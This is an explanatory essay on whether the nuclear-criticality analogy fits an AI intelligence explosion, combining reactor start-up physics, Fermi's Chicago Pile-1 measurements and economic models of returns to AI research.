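# The nuclear criticality analogy for an intelligence explosion, and where it breaks down

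## What the comparison with a nuclear reactor claims, and where it comes from

The nuclear criticality analogy compares progress in artificial intelligence (AI) with the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Workers can stack uranium for weeks without dramatic change, until one more layer starts a self-sustaining reaction. Some writers on AI expect machine intelligence to follow a similar course. They expect people to improve AI systems step by step, with little help from the systems themselves, until the systems reach a level of ability at which they start to improve their successors faster than people ever did. This outcome is usually called an intelligence explosion.

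How much warning anyone would get of an intelligence explosion depends partly on whether the comparison holds. If AI behaves like a uranium pile, forecasters can learn very little about the next year from a decade of steady progress.

### Fission and the multiplication factor

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium. A neutron (one of the two kinds of particle that make up a nucleus) strikes the nucleus and splits it in two, which releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these neutrons escape, and others are absorbed without causing fission. The rest split more uranium nuclei, and this repeating process is called a chain reaction. Reactors were originally called "piles" because the first one was a stack of blocks.

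The multiplication factor, written k, is the average number of new fissions that the neutrons from one fission cause. If k is 0.9, a thousand fissions cause 900 more, those cause 810, and the fiftieth round has about 5. If k is 1.1, the same thousand cause 1,100, then 1,210, and the fiftieth round has about 117,000. Physicists call a pile subcritical when k is below 1, critical when it equals 1 and supercritical when it is above 1. Builders raise k by making the pile larger, so that a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. They lower it with control rods, which absorb neutrons.

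A chain reaction also needs a source, meaning a supply of neutrons from outside the reaction, to start it. Uranium is itself a weak source, because its nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. In a subcritical pile every chain dies out, but the source keeps starting new ones, so activity holds at a steady level and would fade without the source. A supercritical pile needs no source once the reaction has started, so k = 1 is the threshold at which the reaction can sustain itself.

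### The research loop and Good's argument

The AI counterpart of the chain reaction is a research loop. Engineers build an AI system, the system helps with the programming and experiments for its successor, and the better successor helps more. An improvement in AI corresponds to a neutron, since it may lead to several further improvements or to none. The neutron source corresponds to every research input that does not come from AI, mainly human researchers and the computer chips they buy.

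The loop's counterpart to k is the loop gain. Suppose AI software gets 1 per cent better. If one trip round the loop turns this into a further gain of less than 1 per cent, the effect shrinks each round, and progress continues only as fast as people and chips drive it. If the further gain is more than 1 per cent, each improvement leads to a larger one, and progress speeds up even without more people or chips.

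The classic argument that such a loop would run away comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion.'" Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it fairly probable that, if a machine of ordinary human ability could be built, twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one.

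Good's argument establishes that a loop exists, but not how strong it is. If each machine designs the next, the first redesign might bring a gain of 10 per cent, the second 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent and so on. Every machine then designs a better one, as Good's premise requires, yet the total improvement levels off at about 21 per cent. To conclude that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, Good needs a further premise that the gains do not shrink too quickly, which he does not supply in his paragraph. Later writers have tried to supply it, including Yudkowsky, whose *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* starts from the same paragraph.

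### Turing's subcritical minds

The nuclear image is older than Good's argument, and it was not first used to describe machines that build machines. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) was replying to an objection from Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century writer on mechanical computation, that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. On her view, a person can put an idea into a machine, and the machine will respond briefly and then fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also compared the mind to an atomic pile of less than critical size. An idea enters the mind as a neutron enters the pile from outside, causing a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance would very likely grow until it destroyed the pile.

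He then applied the same test to minds. Most human minds, he wrote, are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A "smallish proportion" are supercritical, and a single idea may lead such a mind to a whole theory made up of secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. He classed animal minds as very definitely subcritical, and asked whether a machine could be supercritical.

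Turing was writing about originality. In his passage, ideas multiply, but the mind that produces them stays the same size. His supercritical people also stop once they finish a theory, whereas a supercritical pile does not stop without help. Some limit must therefore cut off the growth of ideas, but Turing did not discuss what it is. He said that he did not offer the comparison as a convincing argument, and classed it with "recitations tending to produce belief."

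### The Chicago pile in arguments about self-improving AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, applied the comparison to self-improvement during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to develop far more gradually. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) lists ways a steady process can produce a sudden change. In a cascade, each event opens the way to a different one, as farming led to trade records and trade records led to writing. In a cycle, the output of a process repeatedly becomes its input. Yudkowsky's example of a cycle that changes suddenly was Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built layer by layer under a university sports stand in 1942. A k of 0.9994 is almost the same number as a k of 1.0006, but there is "one hell of a big difference" between the piles that have them, so the pile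 behaved very differently with 57 layers than with 56.

The story shows that small, equal additions to a cycle can carry it across a sharp boundary, but not that AI research has such a boundary. Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact. A neutron can repeat the same kind of collision indefinitely, but a programmer cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so each gain takes a new invention. Discoveries also have no common unit, which makes it hard to count how many of them one discovery produces. Yudkowsky dealt with this by taking a broad average. If improvements trigger further improvements regularly enough, the AI has something like a multiplication factor.

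The first commenter on the post objected that Hanson would not have disputed any of it, since he knew that cycles can run away and only doubted that this one would. The commenter added that Fermi succeeded because he had a trusted model that gave a precise prediction, and that in this debate Hanson was the one with a model. A second commenter replied that Hanson had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events, while Fermi had a mechanism. He also said, in what seems a fair verdict on the post, that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model yet either, so the story made a takeoff plausible but could not quantify it.

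A different confusion comes from the history of nuclear weapons. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI progress, pointed out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that this history contains two abrupt changes, which people tend to conflate. The first is the jump in explosive power. In 1940, she noted, nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as potent, and by 1960 the ratio had reached 5 million. The second is a single pile going from almost inert to extremely reactive. The analogy with AI concerns only the second change.

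Grace also checked whether explosive power might have jumped because a nuclear weapon needs so much concentrated uranium to work at all that weak ones were never possible. This can't be the main explanation, because physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear detonation. Even if the weapons had grown steadily stronger over those years, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress at the historical rate. The jump came from the energy source. Chemical explosives also rely on chain reactions, but nuclear reactions release vastly more energy, and nothing in nature falls in between. Grace saw no obvious equivalent in AI, and she warned against inferring that AI must arrive abruptly because the bomb did.

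People still make that inference, sometimes alongside the better argument. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the pace of AI progress in a long online chat. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), had argued that systems mediocre at self-improvement will come before systems that are great at it, so the world will have warning of the great ones. Yudkowsky accepted the order of events but denied that it would give the world much time. He agreed that there was an almost critical pile before the first critical one: "Yes, one hour earlier." More generally, he said, there is a huge gap in behaviour between a k of 0.999 and a k of 1.001. But he also remarked that nobody had built a "preatomic bomb" with a fraction of the effect. That remark is about the history of explosives, and it is evidence about how often technologies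 leap, not about feedback loops.

The difference in activity between a pile at 0.999 and one at 1.001 becomes as huge as Yudkowsky said, but only after thousands of rounds of fission. If the two piles start equally active, with no neutron source, the second is about seven times as active as the first after 1,000 rounds and nearly 500 million times as active after 10,000. Neutrons get through thousands of rounds quickly, but a research loop that took a month for each round would need centuries, unless the loop gain kept rising well past 1.001 in the meantime.

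The most recent prominent use of the pile makes a different point, about how well people understand what they are building. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* (2025) is part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book that argues against building superhuman AI. The tale emphasizes the precautions that Fermi's team did not take. They worked in the middle of a large city with no containment building, and young men who had dropped out of high school stacked the pile. No disaster followed, because Fermi understood the reaction. He could predict which movement of the control rod would make the activity climb without levelling off. He also knew that growth would become uncontrollably fast if k went about 0.65 per cent past 1, and he stopped at 1.0006. The supplement concludes that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well.

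This argument concerns ignorance as well as speed. The supplement describes an imaginary team that stacks the same bricks with no theory of fission. A cautious member notices that the bricks grow more active when they come together, infers a process that reinforces itself, and suspects a threshold. His colleague replies that there is no reason to stop, because the experts cannot agree where the threshold lies. The cautious member thinks the disagreement is a reason to worry more, since it means no one can say how close they are. He is right about that, but his case for a threshold rests on having seen the bricks affect each other. The matching evidence for AI would be measurements showing that AI systems speed up the research that improves them, and by how much. Without such measurements, the existence of a threshold is as uncertain as its position.

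### Four claims in one comparison

In Grace's summary of the analogy, little happens as people add material to a pile until it reaches a critical mass, after which the reaction moves much faster than the people who assembled it. This summary contains four claims. The other three presuppose the first but do not follow from it.

One claim is that there is a threshold of AI ability at which the research loop begins to sustain itself, as a nuclear pile does at k = 1. The claim fails if the returns to research shrink so fast that the loop gain never reaches 1, and it is hard even to state if no single number can describe the loop. Of the analogy's claims, this one has the widest support among people in the field. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Only two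 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, although academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The interviewers had invited 182 people, many because they had already written on the subject, so the count is a poor guide to the field as a whole.

According to the analogy, AI below the threshold adds so little to AI research that observers see ordinary progress and have no reason to expect anything else. Yudkowsky's "one hour earlier" depends on this claim more than any other, because a long and conspicuous approach to the threshold would give the warning he thinks will be missing.

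The comparison claims that growth is fast once the system crosses the threshold. The speed depends on both k and how long each round takes. A pile with k at 1.1 in which each round of neutrons took a year would be supercritical, but its activity would take more than seven years to double. In Grace's summary, "fast" means fast relative to the pace of the people who assembled the system.

In both cases, people outside the system push it past the threshold through gradual additions. Fermi's crew laid the bricks and drew out the control rod, and neither step was driven by the neutrons. In AI, researchers write the software and companies buy the chips, with each addition looking much like the one before. The match is looser here because some AI systems help to build AI.

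The texts rely on different combinations of these claims. Turing needed only the threshold. The 2008 post also relied on the slow additions, because its lesson was that equal steps can lead to a sudden change. The 2025 supplement relies on the threshold, the speed, and a further claim that the margin between a useful system and a lethal one is narrow. The margin is narrow for uranium, where the 0.65 per cent figure has a physical cause, but the logic of feedback loops does not imply a narrow margin for AI.

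### Christiano's continuous acceleration

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the leading advocate of gradual change was first Hanson and later Christiano. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread much more widely. He expected the second, meaning that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

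Christiano laid out his reasoning more fully in the chat with Yudkowsky. In each field, AI systems gradually become more useful until their output is comparable to that of the people working alongside them. What happens next depends on how long the systems then take to become twice as useful, which Christiano put at about a year rather than weeks. Total output is the human part plus a faster-growing AI part, so its growth speeds up without a jump as the AI part overtakes the human part. He asked why AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its ability in ten seconds, when it would already have drawn level at a doubling time of a year. He made the same point about the explosion itself. If some system could run away in a day, then years earlier another system could have done so in a month, and that explosion would have happened first.

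Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected very fast growth eventually, but they disagreed about how quiet the period before it would be. Christiano spoke of AI doubling the speed of the whole field's research, then doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to a finite time, in this case a year from the first doubling. Christiano's sum of human and AI contributions resembles a pile with a neutron source, in which the chain reaction contributes a growing share of the neutrons long before k reaches 1.

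Yudkowsky replied that AI might become important through an odd prototype outside the main effort. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny share of the world's spending on transport, and the first atomic pile for a small share of its military research. Christiano thought this unlikely in a field where companies would by then be investing enormous sums and would already have made the easy gains. He said large jumps happen when a problem passes from a lone programmer to a big laboratory. He proposed to track progress by how fast the computing power needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky thought that would be cool to measure but was not convinced that it bore on anything important. They looked for a bet that would separate their views before the end but did not settle on one.

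Christiano too would think a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI in AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to what the systems can do, and then one day became willing. The nuclear equivalent is a crew that keeps building the pile far past the critical size with every control rod in place, then pulls all the rods out at once.

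## What happens in a pile just below criticality

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much warning there would be as AI approached the threshold. For uranium, the physics just below the threshold is simple, and operators rely on it every time they start a reactor.

### How a source and a dying chain reaction add up

Suppose a source supplies S neutrons in every round of fission, which physicists call a generation, and each generation passes on k times its own number to the next. The first generation has S neutrons. The second has a fresh S plus the kS that descend from the first, and the third has S + kS + k²S. As long as k is below 1, each new term is smaller than the last, and the population N settles at

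N = S(1 + k + k² + k³ + ...)

Multiplying both sides by k gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting one from the other leaves N − kN = S, so

N = S/(1 − k)

Physicists call this effect subcritical multiplication, because the pile multiplies the source by 1/(1 − k). The US Department of Energy's training handbook *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993) gives an example with k = 0.6 and a source of 100 neutrons per generation. A single batch of 100 leaves 60 descendants, then 36, then 22, and dies out after ten generations. With a new batch arriving every generation, the total climbs from 100 to 160, 196 and 218, and levels off at 250.

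At that level the pile loses a fraction 1 − k of its neutrons in each generation and the source replaces them. So 1 − k is also the source's share of the neutrons. When k is 0.5, half of them come from fission, and when k is 0.9, nine-tenths do. The chain reaction therefore supplies most of the neutrons long before it could do without the source. (The same formula turns up in a model of AI research.)

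| k | Steady level, as a multiple of the source | Generations until the pile is within 5 per cent of that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,995 |

Raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 8 to the multiple. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 900, although the increase in k is about one forty-fourth as large.

The formula implies that halving the gap between k and 1 doubles the power level. *Approach to Critical* (Groh, 1997), a training text for operators of the Canadian nuclear station Bruce B, gives the rule that adding half of the reactivity a subcritical reactor still lacks doubles its power. In principle, operators could keep doubling the power forever, with each step half the size of the previous one, and never reach k = 1.

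### Slower settling near the threshold

The last column of the table grows as fast as the middle one. After n generations, a pile that starts with no neutrons is still below its final level by a fraction kⁿ of that level. When k is close to 1, the pile takes about 1/(1 − k) generations to reach 63 per cent of its final level and about three times as many to reach 95 per cent. A pile that multiplies the source ten times as strongly therefore takes about ten times as long to respond.

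Real reactors follow this rule only near the threshold. According to Groh, Bruce B settles in about 50 seconds when k is 0.01 below 1, and in 35 seconds when k is 0.1 below. Delayed neutrons, the few that fission releases seconds to minutes late, keep even a deeply subcritical reactor from settling any faster. Nearer the threshold, the reactor needs 6 minutes when the gap is 0.0005 and 30 minutes when it is 0.0001, so a gap one-fifth as wide takes five times as long, in line with the rule. Chicago Pile-1 could take even longer. In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, Fermi (1952) reported that with one of the control strips one centimetre from its critical position, the pile took about four hours to get 63 per cent of the way to its steady level.

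Slow settling also makes it hard to see when a pile crosses the threshold. Suppose three piles start with no neutrons, have k values of 0.999, 1 and 1.001, and each receive one neutron per generation from a source. After 100 generations they contain 95, 100 and 105 neutrons. After 1,000 generations they contain 632, 1,000 and 1,717. By 10,000 generations the first has levelled off at 1,000, the second has reached 10,000 and the third has nearly 22 million. Groh warned operators that after a small addition of reactivity, an almost critical reactor and a critical one both show a gradual rise over several minutes, and there is no easy way to tell them apart by their immediate response.

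### The inverse-count plot

As k approaches 1, the neutron count climbs ever more steeply, but no particular reading marks the threshold, because the formula gives an infinite level at k = 1. Operators therefore plot the reciprocal of the count, 1/N = (1 − k)/S, which falls in a straight line as k rises and reaches zero at k = 1. They plot it against whatever they are changing, such as the amount of fuel or the position of the control rods, and extend the line to zero to forecast the critical point while the reactor is still safely below it.

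They don't need to know the source strength S either, because it cancels out when they divide the starting count by the current count. In DOE's worked example, the counter registers 50 neutrons a second before the crew moves the rods. It then reads 55 at 2 inches of withdrawal, 67 at 4, 86 at 6, 120 at 8, 192 at 10 and 500 at 12. Dividing 50 by each of these readings gives 0.91, 0.75, 0.58, 0.42, 0.26 and 0.10, and the line through these points reaches zero at about 13 inches.

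The readings at 2 and 4 inches already give a forecast of criticality at 13 inches. At 4 inches the crew has moved the rods less than a third of the way and the count has risen by only a third, so the later rise to 500 would be hard to guess from the counts themselves. But the starting count and the reading at 2 inches would have given a forecast of 22 inches, and a crew that relied on it would have gone critical nine inches sooner than it expected. That forecast is probably so far off because there are few neutrons for the rods to absorb near the ends of the core, so the first movements barely change k. The line is straight only if equal steps along the horizontal axis raise k by equal amounts.

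### Layer by layer at Chicago Pile-1

Fermi's group experimented for years with piles that could not sustain a reaction. Fermi, Leo Szilard, Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson began this work at Columbia University in 1939, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016). For the Chicago pile, the group built more test piles, all too small to go critical, and used them to work out what k would be in an infinitely large pile of each material, from which no neutrons could escape. This k was 1.039 for uranium oxide in the best graphite and about 1.07 for uranium metal. In a finite pile, k is lower because some neutrons escape.

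Fermi's group assembled Chicago Pile-1 in October and November 1942. They planned a rough sphere of about 75 layers, each a little over four inches thick. Each night they left an indium foil near the centre, where neutrons made it radioactive, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity. A separate counter in the eleventh layer kept a continuous record. The only neutron source was the uranium's own spontaneous emission, which Fermi called perfectly adequate. He said the measurements were meant to avoid reaching the critical size by accident and to find the critical point before the pile reached it.

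Fermi plotted the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the count at its centre, rather than just the reciprocal of the count. He did this because the count rises as a pile grows, even if the material only breaks even, meaning that its k would be exactly 1 in an endless block. For such material, the count grows with the square of the radius, so the ratio would stay constant. For better material, the ratio falls as the pile grows and reaches zero at the critical size.

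| Layers completed | Foil count per minute | Radius squared (cm²) divided by count | Critical layer forecast by a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 48 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 50 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 55 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

The first three columns are a selection from Fermi's own table. The forecasts in the last column come from drawing a straight line through each reading and the one above it. Fermi drew a curve through all his readings, and it met the axis at about the 56th layer. The straight-line forecasts are all slightly early because the curve flattens as it comes down. They therefore err on the safe side, unlike the forecast in DOE's example, and even the one made at layer 25 is only eight layers early.

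Well before the critical layer, the crew put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile. They took the strips out once a day to check how close the pile was to criticality. They stopped at layer 57, about one layer past the critical size. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the United States Government's official account of the bomb project, also says that control measurements showed the pile had reached the critical size before the sphere was complete. There were still warning signs during the run of 2 December. According to *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, when Fermi had the last rod drawn partway out, he pointed to the spot on the chart where the trace would level off, and it did.

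Fermi needed the daily counts to find the layer at which the pile would become critical. When he compared the finished pile with the test piles, he found that the estimates of k from the test piles were too low by about 0.003 or 0.004. That error is at least five times the 0.0006 by which the finished pile's k exceeded 1. Using the test-pile figures alone, he would have predicted a critical radius about 12 centimetres larger, or roughly three more layers. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* credits Fermi with an understanding that included knowing what to measure as the pile grew, and he needed the theory to choose the right plot.

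### How operators start a reactor

Modern crews also calculate in advance where the control rods should be when the reactor goes critical. DOE advises them to treat a large difference between the predicted and actual positions as a sign that the core is not performing as designed. During startup, they add reactivity in steps and wait after each one for the neutron count to settle, which typically takes one or two minutes, and longer near criticality.

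Many reactors have an artificial neutron source for start-up, because fresh fuel, or fuel that has been idle for a long time, may give off too few neutrons for the instruments to detect. Without one, according to DOE, the crew could withdraw the rods past the critical point while the instruments still show nothing, and power may be rising too fast to control by the time the first reading appears.

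At Bruce B, operators keep a shut-down reactor subcritical by dissolving gadolinium, a strong neutron absorber, in the water of the core. To start the reactor, they filter the gadolinium out. In Groh's example, the concentration begins at 21 parts per million and the reactor goes critical at 1. Removing the first 10 parts doubles the power, removing the next 5 doubles it again, and removing the next 2.5 doubles it a third time. At a steady flow, the filters halve the concentration every three and a half hours, so the first doubling takes more than three hours and the first five take about thirteen in total. The reactor goes critical about two and a half hours later, and all further doublings before criticality happen in that interval.

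Taking water samples is slow, so the crew may plot the inverse count against time instead of gadolinium concentration. The points then no longer lie on a straight line, because the filters remove less gadolinium per hour as less of it remains. Each new forecast puts criticality later than the one before. Groh accepted these forecasts because predicting criticality too early is the safer error. In a process where the additions were speeding up, the curve would bend the other way and every forecast would be too late.

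The crew also slows down on purpose, shutting off one of the three filter columns when the count's doubling time approaches 20 minutes and another when it approaches 10. Groh advised operators close to the threshold to aim for a chosen power level rather than add a chosen amount of reactivity. An operator who stops once the power has doubled has closed half the remaining gap, however wide it was, but one who removes a fixed amount of absorber may misjudge the gap and go past k = 1.

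### How quiet the approach is

Below a multiplication factor of 100 per cent, according to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, "you just have a warm pile of bricks." If anything, "warm" overstates the heat. By Fermi's conversion from foil counts to power, Chicago Pile-1 was producing about three thousandths of a watt at layer 54, two layers short of critical. On 12 December the group ran the completed pile at about 200 watts, some 70,000 times as much. A reactor at Bruce B is typically at only about 0.003 per cent of full power when it is almost critical, even though its power has by then risen a thousandfold. After a ten-month shutdown, it would go critical at about one ten-billionth of full power. Someone monitoring only the heat from these reactors would not notice them approaching criticality.

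Most of the rise also comes near the end. Between layers 15 and 54, the count at Chicago rose by about 12,400, and nearly two-thirds of that increase came with the last three layers. Groh wrote that, deep below the threshold, even a large addition of reactivity produces an "almost unnoticeable" rise in power.

The supplement is right about output, but measurable changes do occur below criticality. By layer 36, with 20 layers still to go, the neutron count was already eleven times what it had been at layer 15. The early readings look flat only on a scale large enough to include the late ones. On Fermi's plot, they were the steepest part of the curve. Even the supplement's imaginary team, with no theory of fission, could have drawn a similar plot from its own readings, but it would have had no reason to trust the line.

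Yudkowsky's "one hour earlier" therefore describes a pile very close to critical. Neutron counts give ample warning of criticality, although heat gives very little. Fermi and his colleagues were measuring multiplication in piles more than three years before one went critical, and in Chicago they could have made a rough forecast before the pile was half built.

### What the warning depends on

The inverse-count plot is reliable only if the source is steady. At k = 0.9, doubling the source doubles the count, but so does raising k to 0.95, and the two look the same on the plot. A source that weakens during the approach is more dangerous than one that strengthens, because it holds the count down and makes the threshold seem further off. The source at Bruce B consists largely of neutrons that radiation from spent fuel knocks out of the heavy water. It weakens over a long shutdown but changes little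 in the hours a start-up takes. If operators doubt that the source is steady, they can look at the settling time instead, which depends on k but not on source strength.

Additions must also be slow enough for the count to settle between them. If a crew takes a pile from k = 0.99 to 0.999 in one step and reads the counter 100 generations later, the count will be 186 times the source and still rising toward 1,000. Anyone who assumes it has settled will estimate k at about 0.995. Settling takes longer as k approaches 1, so a pace that was slow enough at first can become too fast. Each step must also be smaller than the remaining gap to k = 1, or the pile will reach criticality before the next reading.

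Operators need a detector that can register neutrons at the levels the pile reaches, so they install a neutron source for start-up. Fermi put his foil at the centre of the pile for the same reason, since the count was highest there.

Finally, the derivation assumes that the neutrons don't change k. The crew sets k by laying bricks or moving rods, and it stays constant while the neutron population settles. This is a good assumption at start-up, when the reaction is too weak to have a measurable effect on the temperature. If a pile's activity could raise k, the neutron count might never settle between steps, and the pile could cross the threshold after the crew had stopped adding bricks.

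## Returns to software research as the multiplication factor

Fermi could tell how close his pile was to criticality by counting its neutrons, but nobody can count the improvements that a single improvement in AI leads to. Economists instead estimate how much extra progress a field gets from extra research, and several groups have done this for AI software. The quantity they estimate has a threshold at 1 and is the closest equivalent AI research has to the multiplication factor k, although it does not behave quite like k above or below that threshold.

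### The research equation

In these models, the quantity that grows is algorithmic efficiency, A, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given AI performance. A doubles when developers learn to train an equally good system with half the computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that A grew by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 for the task of training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

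The models link inputs to outputs through elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. If the output is proportional to a power of the input, the elasticity equals that power. With a power of 0.5, a 1 per cent increase in the input raises the output by about 0.5 per cent, and quadrupling the input doubles the output.

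The standard equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to describe technology in the economy as a whole:

dA/dt = θ E^λ A^(1 − β)

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, E is research effort (such as the number of researchers) and θ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ describes crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

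The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of A:

g_A = θ E^λ A^(−β)

If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that a team of a given size can achieve. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find, and the same team can sustain the same percentage growth forever.

If research effort grows at a steady percentage rate for a long time, the growth rate of A can hold steady only if A^β rises as fast as E^λ, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as E. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 1.4, doubling all the research ever done in a field multiplies A by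 2.6. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, quotes a much lower r of about 0.32 for the United States economy, at which doubling cumulative research raises productivity by only a quarter.

### When AI does all the research

r only measures how much progress a company can expect from its hiring while people do the research, but it becomes a measure of feedback once AI systems take over. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power C. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = CA.

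Eth and Davidson explain the result with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers. The model starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency. In their first case, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. After two months there are two AI researchers, but they need three months to write the next six papers. Four researchers then need four and a half months to write the next eighteen, so progress keeps slowing. In the second case, each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, so the two AI researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half. Each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total.

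The dividing line is r = 1, where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the one before but there are also twice as many researchers to write them, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. In the first case r is 0.63, and in the second it is 1.71.

The equation gives the same answer. Substituting CA for E makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises with A if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up without growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. In this equation, it also leads to singular growth, in which A would reach infinity at a finite date if the equation held for ever.

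Even if r is below 1, people could see very rapid progress at first. Eth and Davidson consider a world in which full automation has already cut the doubling time of AI software to one month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If r is 3, each doubling is shorter than the last. The next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 81 days.

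### What corresponds to the neutrons

Software research differs from a pile on both sides of the threshold. Below it, the chain reaction in a pile dies out if there is no neutron source. With r below 1 and no growth in outside inputs, A never falls, and AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly. Above the threshold, neutrons multiply exponentially, while A grows faster than exponentially.

The trouble comes from matching A with the neutron population. A neutron disappears when a nucleus absorbs it, but a method for training AI with less compute stays in use after its discovery. A therefore resembles a running total of past fissions more than a count of the neutrons now in the pile. The neutron population corresponds better to the growth rate of A, which can fall as well as rise.

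| | Factor below 1 | Factor equal to 1 | Factor above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons in a pile with no source | die out | stay constant | grow exponentially |
| Growth rate of A, with full automation and fixed computing power | fades towards zero | stays constant | reaches infinity at a finite date |
| A itself | rises ever more slowly | grows exponentially | grows faster than exponentially |

The first two rows now show change in the same direction, but still at different speeds. Below the threshold, the growth rate of A falls more slowly than a dying chain reaction, and above the threshold it rises faster than a growing one.

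### Partial automation as subcritical multiplication

AI systems do some of the research at present and people do the rest. The model below, which is an illustration and not a published result, extends the standard equation to cover this case. Let research effort be

E = H^(1 − a) (CA)^a

where H is human input and CA is the labour of AI systems, as before. The exponent a is the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI labour. It is 0 if people do everything and 1 if AI does everything.

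Suppose that H and C both grow at a rate g. If AI contributed nothing, research effort would also grow at g and A would grow at rg. But growth in A adds to AI labour, which raises the growth of research effort by a times rg. The extra effort adds ra times rg to the growth of A, this adds to AI labour in turn, and so on. Adding up all the rounds gives

g_A = rg(1 + ra + (ra)² + ...) = rg/(1 − ra)

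This is the formula for subcritical multiplication, S/(1 − k), with source strength S = rg and multiplication factor k = ra. The table shows the result when r is 1.5.

| a | k = ra | Steady growth rate of A | Share of this growth that comes through the AI loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5g | none |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.1g | 30 per cent |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.75g | 60 per cent |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 15g | 90 per cent |

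As in the pile, equal increases in a have very unequal effects. The first increase of 0.2 adds about 0.6g to the growth rate, and the last adds more than 11g. The loop can sustain itself once a reaches 1/r, which is two-thirds in this example. If r is above 1, that point comes before AI does all the research, but if r is below 1, even full automation isn't enough, because k can never exceed r.

The source in this analogy corresponds to the growth of outside inputs rather than their size. A steady source keeps a subcritical pile going, but a fixed number of researchers and chips does not keep A growing at a steady rate, because ideas keep getting harder to find. If companies stopped adding people and chips, g would be zero and progress would gradually slow, even with many thousands of people still at work. This is easy to miss in the verbal form of the analogy, which treats the research staff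 as the neutron source.

The formula gives the level at which growth settles, but it leaves out how growth gets there. Since g_A = θ E^λ A^(−β), its own percentage rate of change is λ times the growth rate of E minus β times the growth rate of A. Research effort grows at g + a g_A, so

dg_A/dt = g_A[λg − (β − λa)g_A]

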